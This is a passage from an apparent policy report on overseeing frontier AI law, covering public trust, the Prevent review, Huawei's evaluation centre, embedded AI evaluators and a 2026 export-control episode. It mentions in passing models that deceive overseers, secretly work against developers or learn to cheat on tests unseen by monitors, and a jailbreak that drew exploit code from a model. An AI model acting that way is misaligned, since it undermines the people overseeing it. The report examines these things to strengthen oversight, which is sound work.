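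In the other experiment, participants read a short verdict that either cleared or criticised the department. Some learned that the verdict came from the judge's inquiry. Others learned that it came from a politician, who was the minister if the verdict was favourable and the leader of the opposition if it was critical. The wording was otherwise the same. Participants then rated how biased the verdict was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan converted their ratings into a credibility score out of ten.

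| Source of the verdict | Favourable to the department | Critical of the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The judge was much more credible than the politician when criticising the department, but hardly more credible when clearing it. This fits the theoretical argument that people who suspect a reviewer has been captured will still believe its criticism. The finding is discouraging for a government that hopes a reviewer's approval will reassure people.

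Participants who read a critical verdict blamed officials more than those who read a favourable one, rating their responsibility at an average of 7.69 on a ten-point index, against 6.97. But the judge's verdict did not shift blame significantly more than the opposition leader's, even though people found the judge's criticism more credible.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. After Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded participants who failed simple questions about the text, 399 remained, divided among six groups. The story also made the department look guilty, and participants rated the critical verdicts as more accurate. People can reasonably doubt a verdict that contradicts the facts they have just read, so the favourable verdict might have been more credible if the story had made the department look innocent.

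Real events in the year before the experiment followed a similar pattern. In 2003 Lord Hutton investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons scientist. Lawyers and politicians praised Hutton's handling of the hearings, and many expected a damaging report. When the report largely cleared the government, critics called it a whitewash. After the report, Tony Blair's net score on honesty was minus 45, only three points better than before.

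A standing reviewer might win more public trust than Hutton, an inquiry judge who delivered one report on one scandal. A reviewer who had criticised the government several times could point to that record when finding that a law works. The experiment did not test this. It was also a single experiment with one invented story, carried out more than 20 years ago, so it is weak evidence about how people would react to a reviewer of AI law.

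If the pattern holds, the reviewer would find it hardest to report that a rule is too strict. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% of respondents were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Even a correct finding that a testing duty wasted developers' money would confirm that suspicion for many people.

The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* warns that high costs, delays and a failure to implement recommendations can undermine confidence in public inquiries. It also criticises the rule that only ministers can decide whether to hold an inquiry, because they are often responsible for the institution under investigation.

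### The boycott of the Prevent review

Behaviour can show distrust more clearly than poll answers, because people who act on their distrust have to give something up. The review of Prevent is the best British example.

Since 2015, schools, hospitals and councils have had a legal duty to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism, and they often do so by referring individuals who worry them. Supporters believe the programme has diverted people from violence. Critics say it treats Muslims as suspects and makes pupils and patients afraid to speak freely. In early 2019, Parliament required an independent review to report by August 2020.

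In August 2019, without an open competition, the government appointed Lord Carlile, the former reviewer of terrorism law, to review Prevent. Few people knew the subject better, but he had overseen an earlier government review of Prevent, had sat on its oversight board, and had told the Lords that he might be somewhat biased towards a programme in which he had played a part. Rights Watch (UK), a human rights charity, challenged the appointment in court. The government withdrew it that December, before a court ruled on whether Carlile was too close to the programme.

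Ministers then held an open competition, and in January 2021 they chose William Shawcross, a writer who had chaired the Charity Commission. The competition dealt with the objection to the process but not the worry about the reviewer's views. In 2012, as director of the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank, Shawcross had described Europe and Islam as one of the most terrifying problems of the future. Seventeen groups, including Amnesty International UK, Liberty and the Runnymede Trust, announced a boycott of the review in February, and more than 450 Muslim organisations joined them in March. They thought giving evidence would lend legitimacy to a review whose conclusions they could already predict.

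The government argued that Shawcross had relevant experience and had won the post in a fair competition. It is also hard to find anyone who understands Prevent and has no opinion about it. A well-known opponent of the programme would have had the same trouble with the police and the Home Office that Shawcross had with Muslim groups.

The report came out in February 2023, two and a half years after the original deadline. Shawcross supported Prevent's aims but thought it paid too little attention to Islamist ideology. Islamist cases made up about 80% of live counter-terrorism police investigations but only 22% of referrals to Prevent in 2020–21. The two figures need not match, because a teacher may refer a troubled pupil long before there is anything for the police to investigate.

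Suella Braverman, the Home Secretary, accepted all 34 recommendations of the Prevent review on the day it was published. A year later the Home Office said it had completed 30 of them, including one for a new unit to handle complaints about Prevent. Amnesty rejected the review as biased against Muslims.

Shawcross's review did little to persuade the programme's critics, even though ministers accepted all of its recommendations, compared with 66% of Jonathan Hall's on terrorism law. Shawcross had to work without evidence from many of the organisations that knew the critics' complaints best. Judging the two reviewers only by their acceptance rates would miss these problems.

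The choice of reviewer may not have been the only reason for the boycott. Most of the boycotting groups had opposed Prevent for years, and some would probably have rejected any report that supported it. These groups also did not speak for every British Muslim. Most people in the Crest survey supported Prevent, at least with reservations, after hearing a neutral description of it.

Weak legal independence does not always lead witnesses to boycott an inquiry. Under UK law, a minister can end the appointment of a statutory inquiry's chair and withhold material from publication. When the law was new, many people feared that these powers would make witnesses refuse to take part. That has not happened, according to evidence given to a UK parliamentary committee. One reason is that statutory inquiries can compel witnesses. Another may be that witnesses care more about who the chair is than about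 powers that ministers rarely use.

### Whose trust the reviewer needs

The boycott shows why an average for the whole public is a poor measure of trust. A reviewer trusted by 80% of people would do very well in a poll, but it would not get the evidence it needed if the people most affected by the law did not trust it.

It was fairly clear who those people were for Prevent, but it is less clear for AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, those who most expected AI to harm them included older people, people without higher education and people with little confidence in using digital technology. They also felt least able to influence how the government regulates it. Unlike British Muslims, they have no network of mosques and charities that could organise a boycott, so a reviewer might not notice if they had no faith in the office.

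Some groups' main worries about AI may fall outside a frontier AI law. NatCen found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public overall. A reviewer could do excellent work on OpenAI's incident reports without addressing this concern.

National polls are also too small to measure trust within such groups. A group that makes up 4% of a 1,928-person poll has about 77 respondents, which gives a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, included extra samples of 250 Black British and 250 South-East Asian adults. Anyone tracking these groups' trust in a reviewer of AI law would need similar extra samples.

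Parliament needs a different kind of reassurance, because MPs can question the reviewer in person and many will already know the reviewer's work. Carlile's years of close involvement with Prevent helped him in the Lords, where members knew his work, but made him unacceptable to Rights Watch. A reviewer of AI law who had advised ministers on it for ten years would probably have a similar advantage in Parliament and face similar objections outside it.

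Developers have to believe that the reviewer understands their technology and will keep their secrets. A former Anthropic or Google DeepMind engineer could satisfy them that he or she understands the technology. But 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 51% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Many of these respondents would see the engineer as the industry's choice. They would more readily trust a prominent safety campaigner, but developers would not. The statute could still force developers to produce documents, but their staff would be less likely to mention a problem that the reviewer had not thought to ask about.

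Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Developers will talk more freely if the reviewer promises to keep more of what they say confidential, but the public will then see less of the evidence behind the findings. If the 2004 experiment is a fair guide, finding fault also makes an overseer more credible to the public, but a reviewer who criticised a developer every year for that reason would soon, and deservedly, lose the developer's cooperation.

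Some of these conflicts are easier to manage if more than one person shares the role. A lawyer with no history in AI could lead the office, with engineers as advisers and a panel of critics who can see the draft terms of reference before the work starts. Carlile and Shawcross each lost the confidence of important groups before publishing anything, so consulting such groups on the appointment would be more useful than consulting them on the finished report.

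## Observations of outside access to technology developers

An outsider who examines a technology company needs access to its confidential information, and the company usually decides how much to share. The best long record of this comes from telecoms, where people with British security clearance spent at least ten years inspecting the products of the Chinese company Huawei from inside a centre that Huawei owned. AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in autumn 2026.

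### Cleared inspectors inside Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. British phone companies were installing Huawei's equipment, and ministers worried that a hostile state could use it to spy on people or cut off their communications. HCSEC's engineers searched the products and their source code for weaknesses. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed the staff.

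In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. It wanted employees of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to staff the centre. The National Security Adviser reviewed the centre and disagreed, partly because Huawei's employees had better access to its code and engineers. The government kept Huawei's employees in place and in early 2014 added an Oversight Board to check the centre's competence and independence. A senior GCHQ official chaired the Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and other members from government and the telecoms industry.

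The government, not Huawei, controlled the vetting of the centre's staff. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre sponsored staff for Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it. An AI reviewer who hired engineers from industry would probably face a similar wait, so the reviewer's office would need to start vetting people well before the law took effect.

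The centre had a budget for 42 staff but ended 2019 with 39. That year it evaluated 42 products and examined four networks in depth. Six people resigned, and the Board expected trouble replacing them because private employers wanted the same specialists.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early verdicts were favourable. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* assured the National Security Adviser that Britain had sufficiently reduced any risks from Huawei's equipment in 2015–16. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* gave "only limited assurance" for 2017–18, because the centre's work had exposed new risks in British networks.

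"Limited assurance" meant that Huawei's software was too badly made for anyone to promise that the risks would stay manageable, not that anyone had found a secret back door. When the Board gave the same verdict in 2019, it blamed the defects on poor engineering and ruled out Chinese state interference as their cause, Li and Soo reported at the time.

HCSEC's engineers could read Huawei's source code, but they struggled to prove that the software running in British networks was built from it. The Board called this the problem of binary equivalence, and the centre was still reporting on it in 2019. The Board's favourable verdict for 2015–16 may therefore have been too generous. An examiner of an AI developer could make the same mistake by testing one version of a model while the developer releases another, or releases the same version with different safeguards.

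Huawei promised to transform its engineering, but in its 2020 report the HCSEC Oversight Board had "not yet seen anything to give it confidence" that Huawei could complete the work. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded sustained progress on particular faults from earlier reports, but no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. Similarly, Brazil's repeat audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. Huawei could fix a named fault fairly quickly, but it either found changing how thousands of engineers worked much harder or had less reason to try.

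All the Board's members, including Huawei's own representative, agreed to the 2020 and 2021 reports. The Board also decided both times that it needed no confidential annex, because the published text contained its full analysis. So inspectors with access to a company's most valuable code could publish damaging conclusions without revealing the code. The members may have softened some of the wording to reach agreement, but "limited assurance" three years in a row was still strong criticism.

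### Whether the findings led to the ban

In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of 5G mobile networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In its advice at the time, the NCSC cited the Board's criticism of Huawei's engineering as one reason to treat the company as a high-risk supplier, so the inspectors seem to have had some influence on the decision.

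The ban came six months later and had a different immediate cause. In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer rely on chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, which British inspectors could not vouch for. In July ministers told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Board noted in the foreword to its 2020 report that it had no input into that year's policy decisions.

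The Board had been giving limited assurance for two years by then, and ministers had responded with restrictions rather than a ban. American pressure, the new sanctions and a rebellion by Conservative MPs probably mattered more. As with Anderson's reports on port powers, the inspectors had collected the evidence before events led ministers to act more strongly.

The centre's independence also proved fragile. Each year the Board commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether HCSEC could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. They found no major concerns for 2019. For 2020 they made four observations, including a delay in issuing the letter that gave the centre its authority. The Board was satisfied overall, but complained that uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill had led to a "contractual matter" that in practice limited which products the NCSC could inspect,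 and insisted that the NCSC must choose freely. Even after ten years, an arrangement based on agreements with the company could restrict inspections. A reviewer of AI law would be safer with a statutory right to choose what to examine.

Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate, because British phone companies might have stopped buying from it if it had refused. An American AI developer has less to lose in Britain, which is a much smaller market for it than the United States. It could also threaten to delay releasing a model in Britain, which would annoy British businesses that wanted to use it.

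### Testing by consent

AISI has no equivalent of the Banbury centre inside any AI company, and no legal remedy if a developer refuses a test.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), by early September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Some people in the UK feared that Washington would become the only place where governments review frontier AI. On the day of the report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

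Anthropic might have had a reasonable basis for refusing AISI, such as a lack of time before the release or doubts about sharing an unreleased model with a foreign government. But it was open to another examiner, so it cannot have objected to outsiders in general. A company that can choose its examiners can favour the one whose methods it likes best. It can also choose differently for each model, which makes it hard to compare models over time.

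Voluntary testing also distorts the public record. If a developer submits only the models it is confident about, good results reveal little about its other models. A reviewer could partly correct for this by publishing a list of every model the developer released in the past year, who asked to test each one, and how the developer answered. Compiling the list would take no technical skill, and publishing it would reveal no trade secrets.

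Developers let outsiders test models before release, sometimes quite widely. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it supplemented the tests under its own safety framework with outside tests of several dangerous abilities, including deceiving the model's overseers, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. The outside tests could show what the model was able to do, but they could show much less about whether OpenAI had dealt with the results responsibly.

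### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should not edit the main findings that outside evaluators publish. Within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks, reports that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

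The companies were most worried about embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. They feared these evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have the company's own employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both proposals would have protected secrets but made it much harder for evaluators to find problems. An engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about a skipped safety test when a colleague is sitting beside them. And an evaluator limited to one company cannot compare its practices with a competitor's, which may be the quickest way to notice that one of them is unusually careless.

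Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

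Anthropic's answer confirms part of the story, since a right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control. That control has some justification, because a newcomer could misread a test or accidentally publish a dangerous detail. But a company could address both risks by commenting on the report and requesting specific cuts. A right of approval also lets the company block a report that is correct and safe but embarrassing.

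On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

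OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo's are the most detailed. A team of six would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether its models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether anyone would notice. Apollo would publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.

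Under these terms OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. This is better than letting OpenAI approve the report, but readers could still get a conclusion without any of the evidence for it. They would then have to trust Apollo's reputation, much as Lord Elton expected Parliament to trust the terrorism reviewer's in 1984.

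The rule on conversations is stricter. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over what Apollo can publish about problems that nobody writes down. The British terrorism reviewer, by contrast, needs no confirmation from the Home Office before publishing what a police officer said in an interview.

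Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he thinks the company chose good evaluators. But he points out that the terms fall short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. The terms give access to selected models, relevant training data and particular researchers. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

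By mid-November METR had agreements with both companies, so the proposed ban on working for two developers at once did not stop METR as an organisation from doing so. The companies may still prevent individual METR employees from working with both.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers cannot check the statement, but an evaluator who signed a false one would be risking their reputation. A law could limit the damage from redaction by requiring a similar statement in every published assessment. Adding one would take little effort, and a refusal to sign would be informative.

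### What each kind of access reveals

The arrangements that developers have accepted so far form a rough ladder, from using the public product to working almost as an employee.

| Access | Example | What an examiner could find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | Anyone with an account | Harmful behaviour after release | What the developer saw in its own tests |
| An unreleased model | Outside tests of GPT-5, described by OpenAI | Dangerous abilities before release | How the developer responds to the results |
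| Documents and interviews | Review of Anthropic's risk report by METR | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims | Files and incidents that nobody mentions |
| Internal models and their written reasoning | Review of four developers by METR | Signs that a model means to do something its developer forbids | How training produced the behaviour |
| Training records | Apollo's and METR's work at OpenAI, described by Mowshowitz | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour and monitors missed it | Training outside the agreed scope |
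| Employee-like access | METR's work at Anthropic, described by Anthropic | Problems the examiner did not know to ask about | Whatever the company keeps from most employees |

Documents and interviews may be the most useful kind of access for a reviewer of a law. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company gave it unredacted internal papers, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. With similar material, a reviewer could find out when a developer first knew about an incident and why it decided not to report it. This work takes patience and some technical advice but very little computing power. Its weakness is that the reviewer depends on the developer to supply the papers, as METR depended on Anthropic. Canada's security reviewers had the same difficulty with signals intelligence records they could not search themselves.

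In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally, including the models' raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes can reveal that a model knew it was breaking a rule. But they are an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so an examiner who found nothing suspicious in them could not rule out a problem.

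Training records help an examiner find the causes of a model's behaviour. In one planned assessment at OpenAI, METR would examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR would look at copies of the model saved at different stages, along with records of what the model did and what the monitoring systems flagged. It might find that the model learned halfway through training to cheat on tests and that the monitors missed it. METR would set its own priorities, but only within that run, so it would miss the worst behaviour if that occurred in another run.

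Even complete access to an AI model would reveal less than HCSEC could learn from Huawei's code. Programmers write telecoms software, and another programmer can follow what each line is for. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced automatically by training, and nobody can read them in this way. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the field is young. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science of evaluation and about evaluators' independence.

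Deeper access takes more staff and money. Apollo's plan of six people for four months is two person-years of work, for one company and one group of questions. Repeating it every year at the six companies that signed the White House accord would take about 12 full-time specialists. The Australian government planned eight staff for its Monitor, and they also have a whole field of law to review. METR, which works on several developers at once, says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small public office could not match that, so it would have to rely on evidence from others for most technical questions.

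For a developer, the main drawback of outside access is the risk of a leak, which is a real concern. Each extra person with access to a company's systems is another target for hackers and another possible recruit for a rival. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models, and others later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information either time. An examiner who held details of how several developers train their models would be a much more attractive target than one who held interview notes.

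A safety finding can also be a trade secret. A source with experience of past negotiations told Reuters that the information companies value most can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a developer might find a cheaper training method that also makes its models more deceptive. The public has a strong interest in knowing about the deception, but an evaluator may not be able to explain its cause without describing the method. HCSEC had this difficulty less often, because it could report that Huawei's software relied on an obsolete component without helping anyone copy the software.

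### Government testers in Washington

Outside evaluators depend on companies. The obvious alternative is a government laboratory, but the American one shows how such a laboratory can lose its independence from the government.

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had unstable leadership throughout 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre hired a director in April who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

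Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a story by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report there to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to the story, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men in the spring to help run the centre, and they were already doing so. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

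These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they came from different news organisations and are consistent with each other. Neither includes evidence that anyone at the White House changed a test result. Critics worry that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that closeness to the President could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money, which it plainly needs.

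If CAISSI still published its results, outsiders could compare those from before and after the change for signs of interference, which would help settle the argument. Because it has stopped, they cannot tell whether the centre is under political pressure or working entirely honestly. The Huawei Board was also close to government, with an intelligence official as its chair, but outsiders could judge it by its reports.

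An informal arrangement is also hard to review. If a statute required CAISSI to report to the White House, a reviewer could examine the reporting line and its effects. If someone only asks officials to report there, there may be no document showing who gave which instruction, so a reviewer would need the right to interview staff privately and to read messages as well as formal papers.

The administration has declined to publish its rules for testing models before release. Semafor reported in September that prominent organisations from both the left and the right had asked for the rules to be released, arguing that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed list of tests for help with biological weapons might be useful to someone who wanted to build one. It is harder to see why the government cannot reveal which models it tests,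 who makes the decision and how long it may take.

A security-cleared reviewer would be valuable here because they could read the whole framework and tell Congress whether officials were following it, without publishing the tests. But a law would first have to give the reviewer access. The task force that Trump set up to lead AI policy has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The President could change its role or close it without asking Congress. By early November, the administration had also not explained how it would monitor the voluntary promises developers made in September.

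### Signs of capture in AI oversight

The developers choose most of their outside evaluators and sometimes pay them. In September Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, when it announced the agreement, that pooled or government funding would be better. The paper adds that no standards for such work exist yet. The experiment on factory audits in Gujarat supports Anthropic's view on funding.

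Anthropic also says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's fee would barely affect it. But the two companies announced a commercial partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture helps its clients use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A damaging evaluation would be awkward for the part of Accenture that sells those services. This doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators would hide anything, and they hadn't yet had time to publish much. But a ban on holding shares doesn't cover other ways an evaluator might profit from a developer's success.

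Goodfire's findings, by contrast, would mainly be read by OpenAI's own researchers, who would use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but evaluators at other small firms may notice that a developer can make them rich, and could become less critical without anyone asking them to. A rule that stopped developers from buying an evaluator for a few years after an assessment would weaken the temptation, but it would also make it harder for small evaluators to attract investors.

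Companies can have an interest in strong overseers as well as weak ones. OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. On Stigler's theory, OpenAI might have been trying to win the centre's goodwill, or to encourage federal testing in the hope of avoiding stricter state laws. It may also have just wanted competent testers. The request would look much the same in each case, and the centre, which has $10 million a year, could use the money regardless of OpenAI's motive.

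People move between developers and overseers in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic, and Matt Clifford also has a new role there. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before becoming the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

These moves show how few people have the necessary skills, a shortage that HCSEC also faced. They are not evidence that anyone softened a finding. A ban on hiring former employees of developers would probably leave an overseer unable to understand what it was reading. Still, Kwak's account of cultural capture is a reason for concern about the influence of former colleagues. Jobs after the post seem more worrying than jobs before it, since an official who hopes to join a developer has something to lose by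 criticising it. A paid waiting period of a year or two before taking such a job would reduce that risk but also put off some good candidates.

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions in the company's November agreements unacceptable. They knew how the company worked and could judge what an evaluator with limited access would miss. A reviewer might learn more from them than from current employees.

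The Huawei Board is perhaps the most encouraging example. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its engineers, and one of its executives was the Board's deputy chair. The Board still criticised the company's engineering year after year. Government vetting, an intelligence official as chair and the annual audit of the centre's independence probably helped. But British officials had little to lose by criticising a Chinese company that the United States wanted to exclude. They might find it harder to publish the same verdict on an American developer that ministers were hoping would invest in Britain.

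## Applying the evidence to a frontier AI law

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Most of what the public knows about the episode comes from the company, and the evidence that would show whether officials were right is secret. This makes the episode a good test case for the proposed office.

### The June 2026 export controls

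Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. That Friday evening, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone.

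Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, criticized the letter for citing national security without giving details. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws.

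Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic then tried the same with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order was excessive, because it removed a model for doing what unrestricted products could already do.

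Talks in mid-June failed to lift the controls, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The government's explanations for withdrawing the controls differ. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", which usually means the risk that a controlled product will reach people who should not have it. In a letter described by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to steps such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Bove (2026) reports a third explanation, that officials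 had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A jailbreak, a diversion risk and a lack of alignment with American interests are different problems, and a user in Toronto who lost access to the model can't tell which one was the reason.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The order looks odd if government experts thought that about the old safeguards, but they may have reached that view only after the order, and other officials may have had intelligence that the testers never saw.

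### A hypothetical review

No reviewer existed in June, so this analysis assumes that Congress had already created one, with security clearance and the right to see both officials' and developers' files. Officials acted under export control law, so a reviewer whose remit covered only a named AI statute would have had no authority to review the order. The analysis therefore also assumes that the reviewer's remit covered any law that officials use to restrict frontier models.

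| Question | Needed from officials | Needed from companies | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did officials know on 12 June? | The Amazon report as they received it, any intelligence, the legal advice | Amazon's record of whom it told and when | Whether the files held any reason besides the jailbreak, within a week |
| Could other models do the same? | Any tests of rival models before the order | Anthropic's exact prompts and every output | The answer without the prompts, within two weeks |
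| Did officials consider a milder step? | Drafts, minutes and messages | Any fixes Anthropic offered, and how long each would take | The options and why officials rejected them, within 30 days of the order's end |
| Did officials expect the models to go offline for everyone? | Any assessment of the effects | Records of nationality checks, and the number of customers affected | The full answer, within 30 days of the order's end |
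| What did Anthropic promise in return? | Lutnick's letter and notes of the talks | Its own notes of the talks | The terms, within 30 days; whether both sides kept them, a year later |

The second question is the most important and probably the easiest to answer, since an engineer with the prompts could rerun them in a few days. The reviewer should check Anthropic's comparison independently, because the company chose the other models and decided what counted as the same result. A list of models that "could" do something also omits how many attempts each one needed, which matters because a model that succeeds on the first attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds on the fiftieth.

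The reviewer would also ask why the government stopped a model on Friday after letting it through on Tuesday. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The testers' files might show whether those tests missed something important or the order was a reaction to something that didn't matter.

Neither side has much reason to volunteer some of the possible answers. By the end of the month, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, technical staff to work alongside the government's testers and a significant amount of computing power, though part of this continued existing work. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials had a reasonable fear on the Friday, learned by the following Wednesday that weaker models could do the same, and kept the controls in place to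 get better terms. They would not want to admit to bargaining with an export licence, and a company that needs their goodwill might not want to accuse them of it.

A review could also have vindicated the government. If it had intelligence that a hostile state was already using the technique, the reviewer could have confirmed that the files contained a serious reason for the order without describing it. Customers would then have had better grounds for accepting the order than Lutnick's word.

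The reviewer could at most have made officials a little more careful about the next order. It would not have directly brought the models back any sooner. The nearest precedent is Hall's report on the Moret stop, which took about three months and produced one useful change to a code of practice.

### Difficulties particular to AI

An annual report would have been too late to help in June, when the order came three days after the release and ended 18 days later. Hall's report on terrorism law in 2023 came out in July 2025. The best answer is for the reviewer to open a short review whenever officials restrict a model or a serious incident occurs, publish it within about 30 days, and keep the annual report for slower matters such as thresholds.

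Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to measure whether review keeps pace with development in *Who Can Say No?*. A developer would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The comparison is meant to reveal "review debt", the unanswered questions that a developer carries from one generation into the next. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A reviewer could record the same two figures for government testers. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that these figures would not measure safety, because a long review can be a bad one.

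A reviewer who reports quickly makes more mistakes, and having to correct a report in public gives ministers an easy way to dismiss the next one.

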